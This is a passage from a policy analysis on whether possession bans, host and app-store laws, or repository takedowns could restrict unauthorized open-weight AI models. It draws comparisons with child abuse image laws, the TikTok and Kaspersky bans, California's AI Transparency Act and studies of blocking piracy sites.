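A weights offense based on section 46A would not cover general-purpose models such as Kimi K3, and neither would one copied from the Budapest Convention. To cover them, a law against unauthorized weights would have to leave out the purpose test, which provides the main reason for thinking that a person who holds the file has done something wrong. A law that used a computation threshold instead would miss most of the tools that section 46A is meant for, because a hobbyist can adapt an image model on a single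 gaming computer.

### Similar proposals elsewhere

The European Commission proposed a new directive on child sexual abuse in February 2024. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted, by 599 to 2, for a version that would also criminalize AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for these crimes. The word "primarily" would protect general models more clearly than the British text does. Parliament and the member governments were still negotiating that autumn. Each member state would also have to pass its own law to implement the directive, so the details could vary.

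In Australia, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in July 2025 to punish people who download or supply technology designed to create child abuse material. The maximum sentence would be 15 years, three times the British maximum. The bill also covered people who collect data to train such tools, which would let police act before a model existed.

An American version could face constitutional objections. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child abuse images, partly because making them harmed no real child. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* to dismiss a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, and prosecutors appealed. If the Constitution protects private possession of some of these images, prosecutors would have trouble defending a blanket ban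 on possessing the tool that makes them.

### People who already have the file

In England and Wales, possessing certain kinds of extreme pornography became a crime on 6 November 2026, even for people who had obtained it lawfully. The Indian Express' *UK to ban porn depicting strangulation, incest from November 6* (2026) reports the government's guidance that possession is a continuing act, so people had to delete their copies before that date. The guidance came out on 16 October, three weeks earlier, and someone who missed the news could easily have missed the deadline.

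Japan allowed much more time when it criminalized possessing child abuse images for sexual purposes. The law took effect in July 2014, but the penalty for possession did not apply for another year. Japan was one of the last rich countries to ban possession, so consensus on banning even this material took decades to form.

Deletion normally ends the offense. In *R v Porter* (2006), an English appeals court held that a man no longer possessed images he had deleted if he could not retrieve them, even though a police expert could. By the same reasoning, Inês would not possess a model she had wiped from her drive, but she would still possess a copy her backup company could restore for her.

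### From a hash match to an arrest

Police find many of these files because internet companies look for them. The exact hashes that could identify an untouched model file would miss a photograph that somebody had cropped or resized. Many services therefore use PhotoDNA, a tool that Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. It shrinks the picture, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes in each square. Two versions of the same picture give similar results. A British case might then proceed as follows:

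1. An American company finds that an uploaded picture matches one on a list of known abuse images.
2. It reports the match to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), as American law requires. The law doesn't require it to look for matches.
3. NCMEC works out which country the user is in and forwards the report, in this case to Britain's National Crime Agency.
4. The police identify the user from internet records, search their home and examine their devices.

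Britain has since added its own reporting duty. Under 2026 regulations, certain services where users share content must register with the National Crime Agency and report the child sexual exploitation and abuse they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety*.

Matching files against hash lists of known abuse images works badly for newly generated images, which are not yet on any list. Companies can use software that recognizes new material, but it makes more mistakes than hash matching. In one American case, Google reported a father for medical photographs he had taken for his son's doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. One argument for an offense that targets generators is that investigators can stop a tool before it produces thousands of unlisted images.

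The method would work best for weights in public repositories and unencrypted cloud storage. A match on an abuse image usually leads police to somebody who has committed a serious crime, but a match on a popular open-weight model would mostly lead them to programmers, students and companies. If a model had 100,000 holders, police would have no obvious way to tell which were dangerous.

### What the figures show

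NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall of 43%, partly because of a new way of combining reports about the same event. NCMEC counted 29.2 million separate incidents in 2024, and by that count the fall would be about 19%. Some of the decline may also have occurred because Meta was encrypting more of its users' messages, which let companies see less.

The IWF confirmed abuse images on more than 290,000 web pages in 2024 and works with hosts to take them down. Its reports of AI-generated material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, according to DSIT. The department notes that each report refers to a web page, which may contain one image or many. The number of images may therefore have risen at a different rate.

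Police in England and Wales arrest around 1,000 people a month for online child sexual offenses, according to UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, which relays a Guardian report. Some are arrested for offenses other than possessing images, and some are not convicted. American federal courts have sentenced roughly 1,000 to 1,500 people a year for image offenses in recent years, and state courts convict many more.

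None of these figures measures how many people have the images, or how many more would have them if possession were legal. Reports rise when companies search harder, and arrests rise when police forces hire more investigators. A country with few reports may have little of this material, or its companies may not be searching for it.

The best evidence that the bans have some effect comes from before the internet. According to a 2006 guide for American police, the trade in printed abuse images within the United States had been almost completely eradicated by the mid-1980s. Smuggling magazines was slow and risky. The internet then made copying nearly free, and the trade recovered even as more countries made possession illegal.

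Pressure on hosts has also had a clear local effect. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, Britain hosted 18% of known child abuse material in 1996 and has hosted less than 1% since 2003. But British users can still reach material hosted in other countries. Similarly, member states of an exclusive development agreement could probably clear unauthorized weights from their own public repositories, but determined residents would probably still be able to get them elsewhere.

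The officers who enforce possession laws seem aware of these limits. The detectives quoted by UA.News expected that it would be hard to monitor compliance with the November pornography rules, and the head of their unit wanted to focus on distributors.

### Scanning private storage and messages

To find more files, the authorities would have to search more private places, many of which are encrypted. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company that carries it can't compare its contents with a list of known files. One solution is client-side scanning, in which the user's phone checks a picture before encrypting it.

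In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos in this way before uploading them to iCloud. To avoid reviewing accounts because of false matches, its staff would look at an account only after about 30 matches. For example, if an innocent photo had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, about 2% of innocent accounts with 20,000 photos would have at least one, but practically none would have 30. Apple suspended the plan a month later after widespread criticism and dropped it in 2022.

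Child-protection groups argue that without scanning, encryption hides abuse that companies used to report, including ongoing abuse. They also point out that a hash comparison reveals nothing about pictures that don't match. Security researchers reply that scanning would put a search tool on the phones of millions of people who aren't suspected of anything. Attackers might exploit the tool, and a government could quietly add other files to the list. A ban on weights would give the authorities a reason to add software that many people use at work to the search.

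European governments have been unable to settle the dispute over scanning private messages for child abuse material. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services to scan for such material, including in encrypted messages. In November 2025 member states agreed on a version without compulsory scanning. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom require scanning of private messages, but ministers said Ofcom would use the power only if suitable technology existed.

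Scanning messages would probably find few large models. WhatsApp limits files to 2 GB, so a sender would have to split a 1-terabyte model into about 500 pieces. Scanning cloud storage would find more, unless the owner had encrypted the file first. Checking for exact copies of a model would produce almost no false matches, so Apple's 30-match rule would be unnecessary. The remaining objection would be that the search is intrusive.

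Border searches are another option. According to the British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, border officers who reasonably suspect a traveller of carrying abuse images will be able to make them unlock their devices for inspection, and refusing is a crime. A similar power could find a model on Inês's laptop when she flew home from a country outside the agreement, but not one she downloaded after landing.

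### Why the consensus may not carry over

Countries cooperate against child abuse images because almost everybody agrees that the images are wrong. More than 170 states have joined a 2000 UN protocol that requires them to punish people who make or distribute them. But it requires them to punish possession only when it is for purposes such as distribution or sale, and the Budapest Convention lets its members opt out of punishing possession. If negotiators could not require all countries to punish mere possession of this material, they would probably find it harder to do so for language models.

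The images also harm real children, who suffer again when strangers look at pictures of their abuse. This gives a government a reason to pursue every copy, however many exist. A copy of a language model has no comparable victim, so the government would have to argue that somebody might misuse that copy, or that the agreement will fail unless everyone gives theirs up.

Companies also lose almost nothing by removing abuse images, and many search for them without a legal duty to do so. Few would search as willingly for a model that their engineers depended on. Airbnb would have to replace its customer-support assistant, and a repository would have to remove some of its most popular files. A state outside the agreement might see the ban as protecting the exclusive developer's monopoly and refuse to hand over the names of people who had broken no local law.

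The British approach might transfer better to a model fine-tuned specifically to help design biological weapons. Most governments already ban such weapons, and few people could claim to need the model for ordinary work. A purpose test would let prosecutors act against the fine-tuned model while the general model it came from remained legal to use. But the test would not help if the general model could already do the same thing, a possibility that worries many supporters of an exclusive development agreement.

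## Laws that bind hosts and app stores but not users

Legislators who think a possession offense is too harsh, or too hard to enforce, can instead regulate the companies that supply the files. The United States did this twice in 2024, with the video app TikTok and with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In both cases, people could legally keep and use the software they already had.

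### The TikTok law

Congress passed the TikTok law in April 2024 because the app's owner, ByteDance, is Chinese. *House Report 118-417* explains that if ByteDance didn't sell the app in time, American companies could no longer distribute it through an app store or host it. The House proposed a deadline of 180 days, but the final law allowed 270, until 19 January 2025.

A company that broke the law could be fined up to $5,000 for each American who got, kept or updated the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so in theory Apple or Google could have owed $850 billion. The law also bars the Attorney General from using it against individual users.

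According to the Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps*, the president can designate other websites and apps under the same law. Model weights probably wouldn't qualify, because the law covers services where people have accounts and share content. Congress would need a new statute for weights, but it could copy the penalty of $5,000 per user, which few hosts would risk. If one banned model had 2.6 million users, Hugging Face would owe $13 billion, more than the $12.9 billion that Nvidia has agreed to pay for the company.

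TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They found that the law targeted foreign control of the app rather than any opinion, so the government needed only an important reason and a law that didn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The government wanted to stop China from collecting sensitive data about 170 million Americans, such as their contacts. It had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what users saw, but the justices said the concern about data was enough to justify the law.

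A similar law on model weights would need a different reason, because a model run on a user's own computer doesn't send data to its developer. Preventing cyberattacks might be one, if testers had shown that the model could carry them out. The law would also be harsher in one respect, because ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling TikTok, but a change of owner would make no difference to a model that is already public.

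### A year without enforcement

Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores on the night of 18 January 2025, and the app stopped working for a few hours. President Trump took office on 20 January and ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days. Apple and Google restored TikTok only on 13 February, after the Attorney General wrote to assure them they wouldn't be punished. Their caution made sense, since the government normally has five years to sue for a civil penalty and a later president might not honour the promise.

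Trump extended the pause four times. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred the American business to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%. By then TikTok had operated for a year past the deadline, although Congress had passed the law with large majorities and the Supreme Court had upheld it.

The threat of a huge fine made two of the world's richest companies comply before anyone had enforced it, but it stopped working once the Attorney General, the only person who could enforce the law, withdrew it. If the members of an exclusive development agreement each passed a host law, one of them could quietly stop enforcing it in the same way. The others would notice, because they could check whether that country's repositories listed the banned models, but they would find it much harder to tell whether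 a member was enforcing a ban on possession.

The episode also showed that people switch to available alternatives. Reuters reported that more than 700,000 new users joined RedNote, another Chinese app, in two days that January. If a government banned Kimi K3 but not Qwen, many companies would presumably switch to Qwen.

### Kaspersky's last update

The Commerce Department banned Kaspersky without a new statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries, and the department's own rules. The department concluded that the Russian government could order Kaspersky to spy on American customers, plant malicious software on their computers or withhold updates.

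From 20 July 2024, the ban stopped Kaspersky from making new agreements with Americans. From 29 September, Kaspersky could not send updates to existing customers, and nobody in the United States could resell its software or build it into another product. Companies that broke the ban faced civil penalties, or criminal ones if they did so wilfully. The department worried particularly about products that contained Kaspersky's code under another brand, since their users might not know it was there. Cursor's customers similarly did not know at first that Composer 2 was built on Kimi.

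The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) states that people who kept using Kaspersky software would "not face legal penalties" but would do so at their own risk. The Commerce Department could have prohibited use as well as sale, because its rules count both as transactions it may prohibit.

It hardly needed to, because antivirus software is of little use without regular updates. In September Kaspersky replaced its program on many American customers' computers with another company's product, UltraAV. A developer of open weights can't remove or replace the copies people have downloaded. Weights also don't need updates, so Inês, the translator with DeepSeek's R1 on a drive in Boston, would have a model that worked as well ten years after a ban as the day before.

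The department could probably try the same approach on weights. Its rules expressly mention hosting applications for download, and DeepSeek and Moonshot are subject to Chinese law much as Kaspersky is to Russian law. But the department would have to show that a foreigner still had an interest in a file given away under a permissive licence, and downloaders could argue that weights are "informational materials", which the 1977 law protects. The process was also slow. The Justice Department referred the Kaspersky case in August 2021, and it took just over three years to cut off the updates, more than five times the average time gap between American and Chinese models.

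### Where people get models

Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, which is headquartered in New York. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that the site has over three million models and is used by 18 million developers and more than 200,000 companies. Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy the company, and it expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that antitrust officials are looking into whether owning the site would give Nvidia control of a main channel through which developers get AI models.

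Their worry is about competition, but if one company can control such a channel, a government can regulate it. Nvidia seems aware of this, since it warned investors that government restrictions may hurt the Hugging Face platform, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*. Nvidia has argued publicly for open-weight models, partly because they help sell its chips, so it would probably fight a broad ban and comply with a narrow one.

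The main Chinese repository is ModelScope, which Alibaba launched in 2022. Hugging Face has been blocked in mainland China since 2023, so Chinese developers already publish their models in both places. An American law could force Hugging Face to remove Kimi K3, but the government would have to make internet providers block ModelScope to stop Americans from downloading it there. Developers can also release a model without a repository, as Mistral did in September 2023 when it announced its first model by posting a torrent link on Twitter.

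| Source of the model | Whom a national law could bind | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Repository with offices in the country | The repository | Remove the model within hours |
| Foreign repository | Internet providers | Block the site, though users can get round the block |
| Torrent | Sites that list the link; internet providers | Make the link harder to find |
| Domestic company that runs the model for customers | The company | End the service |
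| Foreign company that runs the model | Banks and card companies; internet providers | Make it harder to pay or connect |
| Rented chips | The rental company, if it knows what the customer is running | Close the account |

### What happens when a model is taken down

Hugging Face has removed models voluntarily. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a researcher who makes videos about AI, uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from a notoriously offensive 4chan board. After researchers complained, Hugging Face disabled downloads within days, but people who already had the model posted it elsewhere.

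Takedowns by the developer have had similar results. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, was trained on a collection of pictures in which Stanford researchers later found abuse images. In August 2024 Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face without explaining why. Programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working until somebody changed it. Users soon uploaded their own copies, as the licence allowed, and one of those, also on Hugging Face, became the new standard source.

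Civitai, a repository for image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. People had used many of these models to make fake pornography. Some users had saved the files, and two months later the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. A law that bound every repository in the country would have prevented the move to Hugging Face, but the users might have chosen a foreign site instead.

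A repository can also "gate" a model, requiring people to log in and request access before downloading it. Meta does this with its Llama models, which gives it a list of names. A government could require the same for models it wanted to track but not ban. But other users have posted ungated copies of several Llama models on the same site, so for a gate to work, the repository would also have to look for copies, using tests like those in *modelDNA*.

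None of these removals targeted a frontier model that a government considered dangerous. A host facing large fines would search harder for copies than Hugging Face did in these cases.

### Companies that run open models for others

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, by sending their questions to a company that runs the model on its own chips and charges by the token. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, and services such as Together AI and Fireworks specialise in open models.

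A law could also apply to these services, and would probably work better there than on repositories. Customers never receive the weights, so they lose access when the service ends. In June one letter to Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5. For an open model, the government would have to write to each company that offers it, but those companies can be found because they advertise, send invoices and have offices. An inspector could also open an account and use an answer-comparison test, such as Stemma, to check whether a service was selling a banned model under another name.

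The price difference matters even more. Suppose a service charges $3 per million tokens and an H100 rents for $3 an hour. Inês translates 2,500 words a day, perhaps 8,000 tokens in and out, so the service would charge her about 2 cents a day. To run a trillion-weight model herself, she would have to rent seven H100s, which would cost $21 for an hour, almost 900 times as much. The service is cheap because thousands of customers share its chips. If the law closed all such services, most people in her position would switch to a legal model, but a price of $21 an hour would hardly deter a group planning a serious cyberattack.

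Drafters would have to decide what counts as a service. Airbnb, for example, runs Qwen on its own servers to answer its guests. A definition limited to companies that sell access to the model would exclude Airbnb. A definition broad enough to include it would also cover most commercial use of the model. Neither would cover companies that use a model only for internal work, such as summarizing their own emails.

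Firms that rent out chips are harder to regulate because they often can't see what a customer is running. The law could require them to act once they know, as Britain does for hosts of AI image generators.

### California's rule for later recipients

Once people have copies, a host law affects them only if it also covers people further along the chain. California has tried this for a much milder purpose. Its AI Transparency Act requires AI systems to put a hidden label in the images, video and audio they produce, so that others can check whether they are real. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which amends the act, on 30 September 2026. It took effect the same day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026).

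The act originally applied to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the act now covers a hobbyist's image model if people in California can get it. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out that the labelling duties don't apply to text, so Inês's translations don't need labels.

The clause on later recipients concerns people who get a system under licence and then remove the labelling. In the July draft, it worked like this:

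1. The developer's licence must require the system to stay compliant, and must let the developer withdraw permission if it doesn't.
2. If the developer learns that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, it must withdraw that person's permission within 72 hours.
3. That person must then stop using the system or making it available, "including a copy or modified version".

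Before SB 1000, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* gave developers 96 hours and required licensees only to stop using the system. The draft of SB 1000 added the wording about copies and making the system available. Legislators may have changed the draft before passing it, so the clause now in force may be worded differently.

The draft doesn't require developers to withdraw permission from people who use a model that someone else altered. Suppose Inês's brother Rui downloads an image model, removes the labelling and posts his version online. The developer finds out and withdraws Rui's permission, so Rui has to take it down. Inês downloaded his version the day before but didn't alter it, so the developer has no duty to withdraw her permission, and she can keep using it. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of the June version by the California Assembly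 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that developers also need not monitor or investigate what licensees do.

GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are meant to be permanent, so a developer can't withdraw them. Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy disagreed in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (2026). He argues that permissive licences such as MIT let people who redistribute software add their own terms, and that the stricter GPL already ends when someone violates it. He also thinks the systems at issue aren't really open source.

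He may be right about future releases, since a developer can write the new terms in from the start. But a developer who has already published a model under Apache 2.0 has promised not to revoke the permission, and a developer in Hangzhou would have little reason to send notices for the US government. Instead of relying on the developer's licence, a statute could directly order people to stop after an official notice.

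The act's enforcement section also has a drafting problem. It lets officials seek a court order against a licensee who ignores a withdrawal, but it cites the rule by its old position, which the July draft changed. Unless legislators fixed the reference, a licensee could argue that nobody has the power to enforce the rule.

A rule that California passed in 2025 may matter more for weights. From 1 January 2027, the *California AI Transparency Act* bars sites that offer models for download from knowingly making available a system that doesn't add the labels. This makes repositories responsible for what a model does. Because of the word "knowingly", Hugging Face shouldn't have to test three million models, but it will have to act when someone reports one. In Rui's case, the repository would have to remove his version even if he ignored the developer, but Inês would still have her copy on her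 drive.

### What piracy studies found

Governments have for years closed and blocked sites that distribute pirated films, and economists have measured the results. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 s*, studied Megaupload, a file-sharing service that American authorities shut down in January 2012. They compared 12 countries where the service's popularity had varied. Online film sales and rentals rose more in the countries that had used it most, and the closure increased the studios' overall digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5% over the next 18 weeks.

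A site closure in Germany had a weaker effect. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert's *Catch Me If You Can* (2018) tracked the browsing of about 5,000 internet users before and after police shut down kino.to, the country's leading pirate streaming site, in June 2011. Piracy fell by about 30% in the first four weeks, but legal viewing rose by only 2.5%, and the drop in piracy didn't last. New sites replaced kino.to, and users were now spread across several of them, so the next closure would have achieved less.

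Blocking many pirate sites at once works better than blocking one. *Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016) examined British court orders of November 2014 that made internet providers block 53 sites, comparing heavy users of those sites with people who had used them little or not at all. Visits to the blocked sites fell by 90%, total piracy among the affected users fell by 22%, and their visits to paid streaming sites rose by 6%. The comparison covers only about three months after the blocks. When British providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly moved to other pirate sites. *Baywatch* (Poort and colleagues, 2014), a Dutch study of blocks on the same site, found no lasting reduction in the number of people who downloaded illegally.

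The film industry helped to fund the research centre behind the Megaupload and British studies, so a reader might give somewhat more weight to the German one. But the results don't really conflict. Closing one site helps for weeks or months, and blocking dozens at once helps more, although most of the piracy continued even then.

### Whom a host law would stop

Some of this should carry over to model weights. The British results suggest that a government should act against all the large repositories and services at once, because removing a model from one mostly sends people to another. They also suggest that people need a legal alternative, such as Netflix was for British viewers. Companies in a member state would depend on the exclusive developer for that alternative.

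A host law should work better against large models than against pirated films, for two reasons. First, anyone with a laptop can watch a pirated film, but few people can run a trillion-weight model at home, so closing the commercial services that run it would end most people's use of it even if the file stayed easy to find. Second, companies are more cautious than film fans. DoorDash's lawyers, for example, would be unlikely to approve a model that every American host had removed. The first reason does not apply to models small enough to run on a gaming computer.

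In another way it should work worse, because someone who wants a particular model needs to find it only once. Blocking delays people who pirate films because they want new ones every week and have to keep finding a site that works. If 50,000 people download a model on the day it comes out and the government has it removed on the second day, the removal does not affect them. The law would work better against each later release if officials acted before most people had downloaded it.

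Like the ban MacCarthy proposes, a host law would restrain careless companies far more than criminals. Five people who want to break into a bank could get the model from ModelScope, a torrent or a friend, rent seven chips under a false name, and have it running by the evening, so a host law would delay them by an afternoon. If the police found the model on the group's computers before the attack, they could not charge its members under a host law, though they might have a case under an ordinary law on preparing a crime.
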